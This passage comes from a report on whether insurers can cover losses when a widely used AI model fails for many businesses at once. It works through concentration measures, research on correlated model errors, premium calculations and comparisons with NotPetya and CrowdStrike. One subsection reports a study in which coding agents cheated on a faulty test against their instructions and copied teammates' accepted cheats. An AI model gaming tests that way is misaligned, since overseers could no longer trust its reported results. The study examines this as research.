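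An insurer learns little about the chance of a shared failure, even from a huge pool. When 10,000 policies run for a year, the insurer gets 10,000 observations of the ordinary claim rate but only one observation of whether the model failed for everybody. After ten years without a shared failure, the true chance could still be as high as 26% a year, at 95% confidence. The insurer could get more observations by counting every update from every provider, but only by assuming that they are all about equally risky.

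### Spreading policies over several models

An insurer can limit how many of its policyholders one fault affects by covering users of different models. It doesn't have many models to choose from, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the business market for access to foundation models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

Suppose each provider's model has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that makes 20% of its users claim. The expected loss stays at $1,190 per policy however the insurer divides its policies among providers. If the failures are independent, the part of the variance that doesn't shrink as the pool grows is multiplied by the sum of the squares of each provider's share of the policies, which economists use as a measure of concentration. For a 50/30/20 split, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

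*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) uses the same index for farms that rely on shared models to decide how much fertilizer to spread. It warns that the index is not enough when different models make related errors, because the calculation must then include the correlation between each pair's errors. The last column of the table does this for a correlation of 0.5 between failures, which means that if one model fails, each of the others has about a 50% chance of failing in the same year.

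| Division of 10,000 policies | Sum of squared shares | Standard deviation, independent failures | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one model | 1.00 | $1,890 | $1,890 |
| 80/10/10 | 0.66 | $1,540 | $1,730 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.38 | $1,170 | $1,570 |
| Five equal shares | 0.20 | $850 | $1,470 |

With five equal shares and independent failures, a year in which one model fails costs about $48 million instead of $200 million. Such a year should come about once in 20 years instead of once in 100, but the insurer can survive it much more easily. If the failures had a correlation of 0.5, adding more models could not bring the standard deviation below about $1,340. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds a similar limit when people combine several models' answers. Beyond some point, adding another model doesn't help with questions that are hard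 for all of them.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Too few models have failed on a large scale for anyone to measure the correlation between such failures. Researchers have instead tested whether models get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked a wrong option at random. In a second dataset, which covered 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

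Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for insurers if providers' models keep improving. Company names were also an unreliable guide to which models would make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

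In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The result hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

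These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even though they shared only a lack of information.

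*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more general form of this problem. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree, and the usual baseline ignores that some questions are harder than others. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, and two unrelated models each get half of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones wrong. Each model then fails on 5.9% of all questions. A baseline that treats failures as independent across all questions would have both models failing on about 0.35% of them, but they both fail on about 2.5%, roughly seven times as many.

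When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in the baseline for the two collections that Kim's group used, the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real connection between models. If the comparison includes only one company's models, a question that they all get wrong because of a shared flaw looks hard. When Jo and colleagues started with OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but more appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the larger collection contains some groups of related models, and that the evidence from the smaller one is inconclusive.

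Two models may make the same mistake because they share a flaw or because the question is hard. The loss is the same either way, but the cause matters when the insurer decides whether to spread its policies over more models. A differently built model may avoid a flaw that others share, but it will probably struggle with the same hard questions.

The results also vary greatly with the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, compared with 0.74 for older versions of the two in Spiro's study. The correlations among eight other models averaged 0.90. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged which of two answers was better, leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as different versions of Gemini. The correlation between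 a leading model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was 0.07. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models that estimated quantities. At that level, averaging 30 models' estimates is as reliable as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

Several causes could be at work:

- **Pretraining.** In Fortier, Chen and West (2026), *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, models gave similar responses to open-ended requests mainly because of their initial training on large amounts of text. Later training could strengthen a habit but rarely introduced a new one. The experiments concerned metaphors and other open-ended writing rather than factual errors, but they suggest that two products with different tuning on the same base model may be less different than they look.
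- **Gaps in the data.** Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that retraining on the same data helps only if a mistake came from chance in the training process. If the data contain no example of a rare group, every model trained on them may fail that group. For a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 people, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it completely, while a sample five times as large has a 0.7% chance.
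- **Benchmarks.** Gallagher Re's Pocock warns, according to Rosanes, that developers who chase the same benchmark scores can make their models more alike.

Using several models can still help when their errors are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-defense program and ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. But majority votes among groups of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so clearer instructions might have prevented many of them.

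*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar study of 224 programming problems. Programs by different models had more varied failures than programs by one model, but still failed together far more often than they would by chance.

Voting can also lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a deployer wouldn't know which one to trust.

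An insurer can't use any of these correlations directly in its calculation. They measure whether two models have the same weaknesses, but the insurer needs to know whether both will suddenly get worse in the same year. If every model always gets the same tax question wrong, the claims arrive steadily and are already part of the ordinary 1%. They become a catastrophe only if something makes the weakness matter for many policyholders at once, such as a new tax rule or an attack that works on every model.

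Some faults affect only one provider. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed it about a week later after users complained that it reinforced delusions. Deployers that used Claude or Gemini weren't exposed to that update, however similar the models' other mistakes were. Spreading policies over several providers should therefore protect an insurer well against bad updates.

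Pooling should work less well when outside events expose a shared weakness. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets in which AI agents traded. When the agents received misleading information, prices strayed five to seven times as far from their proper values as in a market with only random traders, because the agents failed together. The paper concludes that using more models from more providers doesn't address the main cause. A real market has many other participants and safeguards, so prices there may not stray by the same multiple.

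### Faults that spread between agents

So far, each deployer's agent has failed separately, even when the cause was shared. Agents that read one another's work can also pass faults to each other.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, and they could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

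An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw one there copied it. A firm that relies on a reviewer to stop bad work may therefore also need to remove rejected work from the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time when at least one neighbor cheated and 2% of the time otherwise. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

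The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an insurer shouldn't assume that all of one company's models will resist copying cheats.

The experiments covered only programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheating also didn't always last, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents in business will copy one another's mistakes.

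An insurer needs to know how many further errors each error causes on average. If each causes 0.5 more, one original error becomes two in total. If each causes 0.9 more, it becomes ten. At one or more, the errors can keep multiplying until somebody stops them or the agents run out of opportunities to make them. Measuring a single agent's failure rate would miss this multiplication, so an insurer should test agents in the groups they will work in.

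The policy limit caps what the insurer pays if the agents all belong to one deployer, but the fault can lead to claims on many policies if they belong to different policyholders, such as when a buyer's agent reads documents that a supplier's agent wrote. Spreading policies over several models would then help only if some of the models resist the fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also describes malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, though researchers have so far shown this only in demonstrations.

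### From the same error to the same claim

A shared error doesn't have to produce a shared loss. Suppose a faulty update makes a model give the same wrong answer to one kind of question at all 10,000 deployers:

1. Before the provider fixes the fault, 60% of deployers receive the question.
2. At 70% of those, no employee or filter catches the mistake.
3. At half of the remaining deployers, a customer relies on the answer and loses money.
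4. In one case in five, the deployer is legally responsible for a loss that its policy covers.

Every deployer has the fault, but it causes only 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 420 extra claims. Adding the usual 100 claims means that 5.2% of policyholders claim instead of 20%. The standard deviation of the average loss falls from $1,890 to about $430.

An insurer's losses from a fault in a shared model also depend on what the agents running on it are allowed to do. The insurer could owe less for thousands of agents that only read files than for a few hundred that make payments.

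Some of these protections may also fail together. Many deployers could use a second model to check the first one's answers. The leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were right 89% of the time on average on one set of comparisons. If two models from different providers each have that accuracy and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the second would catch only about 52% of the first one's mistakes, rather than the 89% a deployer might expect. A person checking answers against the company's written refund policy might catch more, since a person's errors come from other sources.

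Models used in hiring can also agree without causing claims. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had picked applicants at random. If the models shared an unlawful bias, an applicant rejected by all 20 employers might have a claim against each of them. But the models may also have rejected some applicants because they were unsuitable, and an employer owes nothing for a lawful rejection.

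Claims can also be more closely correlated than errors. An unexpected change in the law can make deployers liable for mistakes that they have been making separately, on different models, for years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says such changes helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. An insurer could reduce this risk by covering deployers in different countries, because a court's ruling usually binds only its own jurisdiction, but covering users of more models wouldn't protect it.

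### The data an insurer needs

To estimate how much it could owe after one event, an insurer has to know which policyholders the event would reach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists several measures of concentration that it says nobody tracks systematically, including how many agents depend on the same providers, cloud services and tools. An insurer could start by collecting the following from each policyholder:

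| Record | What the insurer can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Provider, model and version | How many policies a faulty update would reach |
| Models inside software the policyholder buys | Whether it depends on a model it doesn't use directly |
| Fallback model, and what triggers the switch | Where the work goes when the main model fails |
| Cloud services, shared tools and data sources | Exposure to failures outside the model |
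| Number of tasks of each type | How often an error would occur |
| Actions the agent can take without approval | Whether an error could cause a loss |
| Links to other companies' agents | How a fault could spread |
| Limits of every policy that might pay | The most the insurer could owe |

Insurers can easily overlook a foundation model that several products share. Suppose an insurer sells through three software companies and believes that each third of its policies depends on a different product. If all three products run on the same foundation model, the sum of squared shares is 1, not 0.33. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* makes this point about insurers' own suppliers. An insurer that uses the same model to handle claims should count itself among the businesses that depend on it, since a fault could disrupt its claims handling just as the claims arrive.

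Backup models can create a new concentration of risk. If 60% of policyholders use model A and 30% use model B, and everyone on A switches to B during an outage, 90% of policyholders then depend on B. If B slows down or fails under the extra load, the insurer could face claims from nearly all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when the main model stops responding, but it can't help with wrong answers until somebody notices them.

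Policyholders share infrastructure as well as models. In Insurance Times' *Dependencies on a small number of dominant providers*, a CyberCube director says exposure is becoming concentrated in computing hardware, large cloud platforms and foundation models. The three largest cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Two policyholders with different models may therefore still go offline together if they use the same cloud provider.

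Loss estimates are rough even after an event. Rosanes reports that a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, according to industry assessments. An insurer with good records could at least list its affected policies within hours and then ask those customers what they lost.

Many deployers won't know which model version their software uses, and an answer they give in January may be wrong by May. If providers shared data with insurers to help with pricing, insurers could also use it to learn which versions each deployer uses. A monthly count of tasks by model version and task type would be enough to identify the policies a faulty update could affect.

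## Whether shared-model failure is uninsurable

An insurer that knows which of its customers a faulty model would affect can estimate what the fault would cost. Some people in the industry think the losses would be more than private insurers can cover. CSIS compares the risk to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, for which private insurers have wanted governments to bear the largest losses.

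### Three senses of "uninsurable"

People sometimes call a risk uninsurable because no premium would cover what the insurer expects to pay. This can happen when a policy has no limit, because the expected loss is infinite if enormous losses are common enough. A limit keeps the expected loss finite. An insurer that promises at most $100,000 could keep the whole $100,000 in the bank, and the premium would only have to cover the expected claims, the expenses and a return on that money.

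More often, insurers could set a premium that covers the cost, but buyers won't pay it. If a house floods every third year and needs $300,000 of repairs each time, insuring it costs at least $100,000 a year, and the owner would be better off moving.

Insurers may also decline to sell cover that they could supply at a price buyers would accept. Each may be unable to raise capital on good terms, for example, or may be waiting for others to go first.

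These situations need different remedies. A limit on coverage is enough to let insurers set some price, and cheaper capital can lower a high price to one buyers can afford. If insurers are holding back for other reasons, a change in the rules or someone to coordinate them may be enough.

### The argument and its weak points

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made the best-known case that shared-model failure is too big for insurers. According to Tom's Hardware, Kalinich thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent. But CSIS quotes him as saying they can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A Gallagher Re white paper, which Insurance Business summarizes, similarly argues that a storm has fairly clear limits in space and time, while a flaw in a popular model could cause losses across many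 industries and countries at once.

Leung and colleagues apply their six conditions of insurability to the same risk. They find that the failure happens by chance, that providers' incident reports give some idea of its probability, and that deployers can't cause it through carelessness because they don't control the model. But the losses are not independent, they have no upper limit, and buyers would not pay a premium high enough to cover them.

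The combined argument has four steps:

1. When a widely used model fails, the losses arrive together.
2. Pooling therefore stops protecting the insurer.
3. The largest possible loss exceeds the capital available to pay it.
4. Private insurers therefore can't cover the risk.

Losses may not all arrive together, even when every deployer has the same fault. In an example from the previous section, a faulty update reached all 10,000 deployers, but only 5.2% of them had a claim that year. Lawsuits can also take years to settle, which gives an insurer time to raise money. The delay helps less than it might because the insurer has to record the loss in its accounts once it can estimate the amount. Claims for sales lost during an outage come due much sooner.

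Pooling fails only among policies that depend on the same model. A large reinsurer can still diversify by combining those policies with hurricane, earthquake and aviation cover, because a chatbot that misstates refund terms doesn't make an earthquake more likely. CSIS argues that a pool of businesses using the same model behaves like a single very large customer. Insurers routinely cover large single risks such as oil refineries, so this is a problem only if the risk is too large.

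An insurer can cap its losses from a shared-model failure by limiting how many policies it sells and how much each one pays. If it sells 10,000 policies that each pay at most $100,000 a year, it can't owe more than $1 billion in claims. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of businesses using a model keeps growing, but an insurer doesn't have to cover them all. The same calculation applies to Kalinich's warning. Armilla offers one customer at most $25 million in coverage. At that limit, 1,000 losses would cost $25 billion, less than the $41 billion that the Palisades and Eaton fires in California cost insurers in 2025, according to Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century*. But 10,000 such losses would cost $250 billion, more than any single disaster has cost insurers.

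Limits protect an insurer only if it knows which policies it will have to pay on. Jia and colleagues (Geneva Association, 2025) warn that one AI failure may affect many lines of insurance at once. An insurer might have 10,000 AI policies and 200,000 liability policies that don't mention AI, and it can't tell in advance how many of the 200,000 a court would make it pay on. Many liability policies also cover the customer's legal costs on top of the limit.

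A low limit also makes the risk insurable partly by leaving policyholders to bear much of the loss themselves. A shop that loses $3 million and collects $100,000 may still go bankrupt.

Even if the first three steps were right, they would show only that the cover is expensive or scarce. Leung and colleagues claim that buyers would refuse the price, but they give no calculation to support this. The summary of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues more optimistically that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, though AIUC would profit if insurers offered them.

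### What the capital would cost

The pool from the previous section shows how large the premium might be. It has 10,000 policies that pay $100,000 per claim. In the one year in 100 when the shared model fails, 20% of policyholders claim instead of the usual 1%, and their claims total $200 million.

The expected loss is $1,190 per policy, so the insurer collects $11.9 million a year for claims. It needs another $188 million or so to be able to pay everyone in a failure year. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that money, they must receive about $15 million, or $1,505 per policy:

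premium before expenses = expected loss + 8% × (loss per policy in a failure year − expected loss)

$1,190 + 0.08 × ($20,000 − $1,190) = $2,695

The next table repeats this calculation for other shares of policyholders. Its first row uses the 5.2% from the example in which many deployers avoided a claim.

| Share who claim in a failure year | Insurer's total loss that year | Expected loss per policy | Capital cost per policy | Premium before expenses |
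|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | $52 million | $1,042 | $333 | $1,375 |
| 20% | $200 million | $1,190 | $1,505 | $2,695 |
| 50% | $500 million | $1,490 | $3,881 | $5,371 |
| 100% | $1 billion | $1,990 | $7,841 | $9,831 |

If every policyholder claims, the premium is $9,831, nearly a tenth of the $100,000 it insures. Many deployers would go uninsured rather than pay that. The $2,695 premium seems easier to sell. Most firms in the Geneva Association's survey would accept a 10% increase in premiums. That increase would pay for the $2,695 policy if a firm already spent about $27,000 a year on insurance, and for the $9,831 policy if it spent about $98,000.

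Insurers know least about the probability of a shared failure, but that probability has a smaller effect on the price. If a failure would lead 20% of policyholders to claim, the premium is about $2,540 when the chance of a failure is 1 in 1,000 and $3,390 when it is 1 in 20. A probability 50 times as high raises the premium by only a third, because the insurer has to hold nearly the same capital either way. Investors who distrust the estimate may want a higher return, though. If they want 12% instead of 8%, the original premium rises from $2,695 to about $3,450.

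A policy that covered everything except shared failures would cost only about $1,020, including the cost of a little capital for an unlucky ordinary year. Covering shared failures too would add about $1,670 to the premium, nearly nine times the $190 it would add to the expected loss. The difference is so large because investors want to be paid every year for capital that the insurer needs once a century. Chubb's decision to exclude widespread events makes sense at these prices, and some buyers may also prefer the cheaper policy.

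A diversified insurer could charge much less. Suppose a reinsurer covers this pool and four other catastrophes of the same size, all independent and each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. It could hold enough capital to cover only one and accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that two or more happen in the same year. Each group of customers would then pay a fifth of the capital cost. The premium would fall from $2,695 to about $1,490, or from $9,831 to about $3,560 if every policyholder would claim.

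The cover could therefore be too expensive from a small insurer that specializes in AI but affordable from a large reinsurer. AI risk would still have to compete for the reinsurer's capital with perils that investors understand better.

### Why insurers hold too little capital

Economists noticed decades ago that insurers offered less catastrophe cover than their finances seemed to allow. Jaffee and Russell (2005), in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?*, give the example of a flood that causes $50 billion of damage once in 100 years, an expected loss of $500 million a year. American property and casualty insurers had about $400 billion to pay claims, so in principle they could have paid for the flood with an eighth of their money.

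The two economists had already offered an explanation in the 1990s. Jaffee and Russell (1996), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, later published in the Journal of Risk and Insurance, argue that the main obstacle is raising and keeping the capital. Premiums arrive steadily, while catastrophe losses come all at once and may come early. In the pool above, shared failures add $1.9 million a year to expected claims. An insurer that saved that amount every year would need a century to collect $190 million, and the fault might appear in the third year. It therefore needs the money from the start, and American institutions gave it four reasons not to hold it:

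- Accounting rules don't let an insurer set up a reserve for a disaster that hasn't happened, so the savings count as profit.
- The insurer pays tax on that profit. At today's 21% federal rate, $1.9 million of savings shrinks to $1.5 million.
- A company with a large pile of cash attracts takeovers, and a new owner could spend the money on something else.
- Regulators are reluctant to approve higher premiums for a company that already looks rich.

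The accounting and tax problems would also apply to money set aside for an AI failure. Price regulation is probably a weaker obstacle, since RAND found no standalone AI policy filed in the admitted market, where state regulators review prices.

Insurers can withdraw cover quickly after a disaster. *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, Reimer's summary of an article by Jaffee and Russell, reports that after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, 93% of California's home insurers left the market or strictly limited what they sold. State law required them to offer earthquake cover with home insurance, and regulators often contested their prices. Jaffee and Russell found the same pattern for floods after 1927, for Florida hurricanes after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and for terrorism after 2001. Before each disaster, cover had been easy to buy and often very cheap.

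They suspected that managers were too afraid of reporting a bad quarter. Most of the studies they cite found that insurers' share prices held up or rose after the California earthquakes of 1989 and 1994, perhaps because investors expected premiums to go up. Insurers' shares fell after the attacks of September 2001, and only those of financially strong insurers recovered.

The managers may have had better reasons than this suggests. Jaffee and Russell also cite an estimate that Hurricane Andrew wiped out about ten years of insurers' earnings in Florida, and four hurricanes in 2004 wiped out another 11 years' worth. If regulators or competitors keep prices too low to cover such losses, leaving the market is sensible.

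When reinsurers do cover catastrophes, they charge premiums that are high relative to expected losses. *The market for catastrophe risk* compares eight explanations for this and finds a restricted supply of capital the most convincing. This evidence comes from storms and earthquakes, which insurers have studied for much longer than AI.

Insurers have started selling AI cover without a claims history, much as they once sold cheap terrorism cover, and many of them could stop after their first big loss. A deployer that can buy this cover today should therefore not count on renewing it after a large shared failure.

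### When nobody wants to go first

Insurers may fail to share a catastrophe risk even when they have enough capital between them to cover it. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which each insurer would be safer if many of them divided up their risks, but none gains by going first. This trap can appear when extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve would predict and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can't lose more than they invested.

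A simplified example shows how this can happen. Twenty insurers each have $100 million, and each covers a different disaster that has a 1% yearly chance and costs $1 billion. An insurer on its own has a 1% chance of failing to pay its claims in full. If two insurers split their losses equally, each owes $500 million when either disaster happens, which is still far more than it has, so its chance of failing doubles to 2%. With five insurers, the chance is 4.9%. But if all 20 take part, each owes only $50 million per disaster and can pay for two in the same year, so the chance drops to 0.1%.

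An insurer that expects only one or two partners will stay out, and if all insurers expect this, the larger arrangement never forms. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might bring enough insurers in together.

AI makes the trap harder to escape in one way, because the example requires 20 unrelated disasters and a few providers dominate the market for foundation models. Insurers can't find 20 unrelated model failures to share, so they would have to combine AI with other perils. The large reinsurers already hold many kinds of risk, so they don't need to build a pool from nothing. The trap applies better to small insurers that sell only AI cover.

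The market can also fail because buyers doubt that insurers could pay. In *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), customers know that they may all claim at the same time, so when prices are low, a higher price can attract more of them. In the pool where every policyholder claims, an insurer that ignored the shared failure could sell policies for about $1,020, but it would have roughly $13 million to meet $1 billion of claims, or little more than one cent per dollar. A well-informed deployer would refuse this policy but might consider one at $9,831 that would pay its claims. The paper shows that the resulting market failure can be stable, so the market may not recover with time.

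Many deployers don't know which model their software uses, so they may not realize that their claims would arrive at the same time as other deployers' claims. They could buy the $1,020 policy and discover the problem only when the insurer failed to pay. For this peril, an insurer's total exposure to each model matters to the buyer as much as the policy's wording.

### Hurricanes, terrorism and pandemics

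Private insurers cover hurricanes on a large scale, and they cover terrorism with government help. Most refused to pay for business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table compares these risks with shared-model failure.

| | What limits the damage | Past events | Models of the cause | Effect on financial markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | The storm's path | More than a century of records | Good models of wind and water | Usually small |
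| Terrorist attack | Usually the area around the target | Few large attacks | Blast models, but none that predicts targets well | Sharp but brief fall in 2001 |
| Pandemic closures | Very little, since orders can cover whole countries | Few comparable pandemics | Models of infection, but not of government orders | Severe fall in early 2020 |
| Shared-model failure | Who uses the faulty version, and for what | No large insured event | None that predicts which update will fail | Probably small unless a major provider collapses |

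A hurricane that hits Florida doesn't damage Japan, so a reinsurer can cover both. Engineers can also calculate how much damage a given wind speed does to a given roof, which lets insurers price storms stronger than any on record. Insurers can't price language model failures this way, because nobody can calculate from the size of a model update how many answers about refunds it will make wrong.

Terrorism is closer to AI in this respect. Attackers change their plans when defenses improve, so old attacks are a poor guide to new ones. The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, and Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the losses. A faulty update should be easier to predict than a terrorist because nobody plans it. But someone who finds a trick that works on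 a popular model can use it against thousands of deployers, and will look for another when the provider blocks it.

Pandemic closures came much closer to the last row of the premium table, where every policyholder claims. In April 2020 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated that closures were costing businesses with up to 100 employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. American property and casualty insurers had about $800 billion to pay for everything they covered, so a few months of full payments would have used it up. The association is a trade group for insurers, so it had an interest in showing that its members couldn't pay. But even payments of half its lower estimate would have used up the $800 billion within a year.

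The pandemic also reduced the value of insurers' investments. In May 2020 Lloyd's of London estimated that insurers worldwide would pay $107 billion in claims and lose $96 billion on their investments that year. A loss like this is especially expensive to insure, because insurers need new capital just when investors have the least to spare.

A faulty chatbot would rarely have this effect. If it promised the wrong refunds at 2,000 shops, an insurer's investments wouldn't fall. The collapse of a leading AI provider might hurt technology shares, but insurers keep most of their money in bonds. Kalinich warns in an interview with Reinsurance News that AI could cause job losses, market turmoil and a cascade of liability claims at the same time. But that scenario is mainly about AI replacing workers, and it could happen even if every model worked correctly.

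Shared-model failure also differs from a pandemic because a provider can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, whereas nobody could withdraw a virus. Its spread is also easier to map in principle, because each deployer runs a particular version. If insurers collected that information, a shared failure would be more like a storm with a known path than a pandemic, but at present they mostly don't have it.

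### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

The best evidence on correlated software faults comes from two events. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine and made their computers unusable. In July 2024 a faulty security update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Microsoft said this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

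| | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | About $3 billion | About 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About $5.4 billion | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion | 10% to 20% |

The figures are rough and cover different sets of losses. The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya, and Property Claim Services, which tracks insured catastrophes, estimated the insured part. Parametrix's figures for CrowdStrike cover only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so worldwide losses were higher.

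Insurers survived both events easily. They were collecting about $15 billion a year in cyber premiums when the CrowdStrike update failed, so Parametrix's estimate amounts to roughly 4% to 7% of one year's premiums. Some companies also had their machines running again before their policies' waiting periods ended. CSIS cites CrowdStrike as an example of the correlated failures that AI could cause. If the comparison holds, it shows that correlated losses can still be small enough to insure.

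CSIS also argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage are counterexamples. AI may still be more concentrated, but the difference is one of degree.

NotPetya caused more trouble for insurers because most of the claims fell under policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded cyber losses. Property Claim Services attributed about 90% of the insured loss to this "silent cyber" cover. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia had launched the attack as an act of war, but the New Jersey courts ruled against them, and the last of the insurers settled in 2024. Leung and colleagues write that the idea of silent cyber emerged after NotPetya and was central to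 Lloyd's rules requiring insurers to state whether property cover included cyber losses. Insurers changed the wording of their policies but kept selling cyber insurance.

AIUC's worst case is a scenario, not a forecast. Rosanes reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses. If insurance covered 10% to 30% of that, as it did for NotPetya and CrowdStrike, insurers would owe $10 billion to $30 billion, less than they owed for the California fires in 2025. The share could be higher if courts ruled that many policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Insurers that could afford the event might still stop selling the cover afterwards, as they did with terrorism.

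Leung and colleagues say a serious failure at a provider would prove them wrong if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage was close to such a test for ordinary software, but it doesn't settle the question for AI, partly because two events can't show how bad the worst one would be.

AI faults may also take longer to notice. CrowdStrike's faulty update stopped computers from starting, which was obvious, and the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A model that misstates a refund period otherwise works normally, so the mistake could continue for weeks. If a fault produces 2,000 claims of $100,000 each over 30 days, each day it goes unnoticed adds about $6.7 million to what the insurer owes.

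## Who could carry the losses insurers will not

Insurers usually divide a very large loss into layers. The deployer pays the deductible, its insurer pays up to the policy limit, and reinsurers cover part of what the insurer owes. Any loss above the policy limit stays with the people who suffered it unless someone else has agreed to pay.

Leung and colleagues compared six ways of dealing with the failure of a shared foundation model and listed them in the order they expect each to appear. The last column adds what was known about each one's use for AI in 2026.

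| Arrangement | What starts a payment | What it helps with | What it leaves | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's indemnity | A claim under the provider's contract | Legal costs, mainly over copyright | Most other losses | In standard contracts |
| Second provider, with warranties | A broken service promise or failed test | Dependence on one model | Faults that models share | Available now |
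| Captive or mutual | A member's claim | Affordability | A fault that hits every member | Captives considered, mutual proposed |
| Reinsurance pool | Total claims from one provider's failure | Uneven exposure among insurers | The total loss | None found by May |
| Catastrophe bond | An outage, withdrawal or level of claims | Shortage of insurers' capital | Basis risk | None found by May |
| Government backstop | An official declaration and a level of losses | Losses beyond private capital | Weaker care, cost to taxpayers | CSIS proposal in September |

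The arrangements near the top need less agreement. A provider can write an indemnity into its own contract, while a backstop needs a legislature.

### What providers promise their customers

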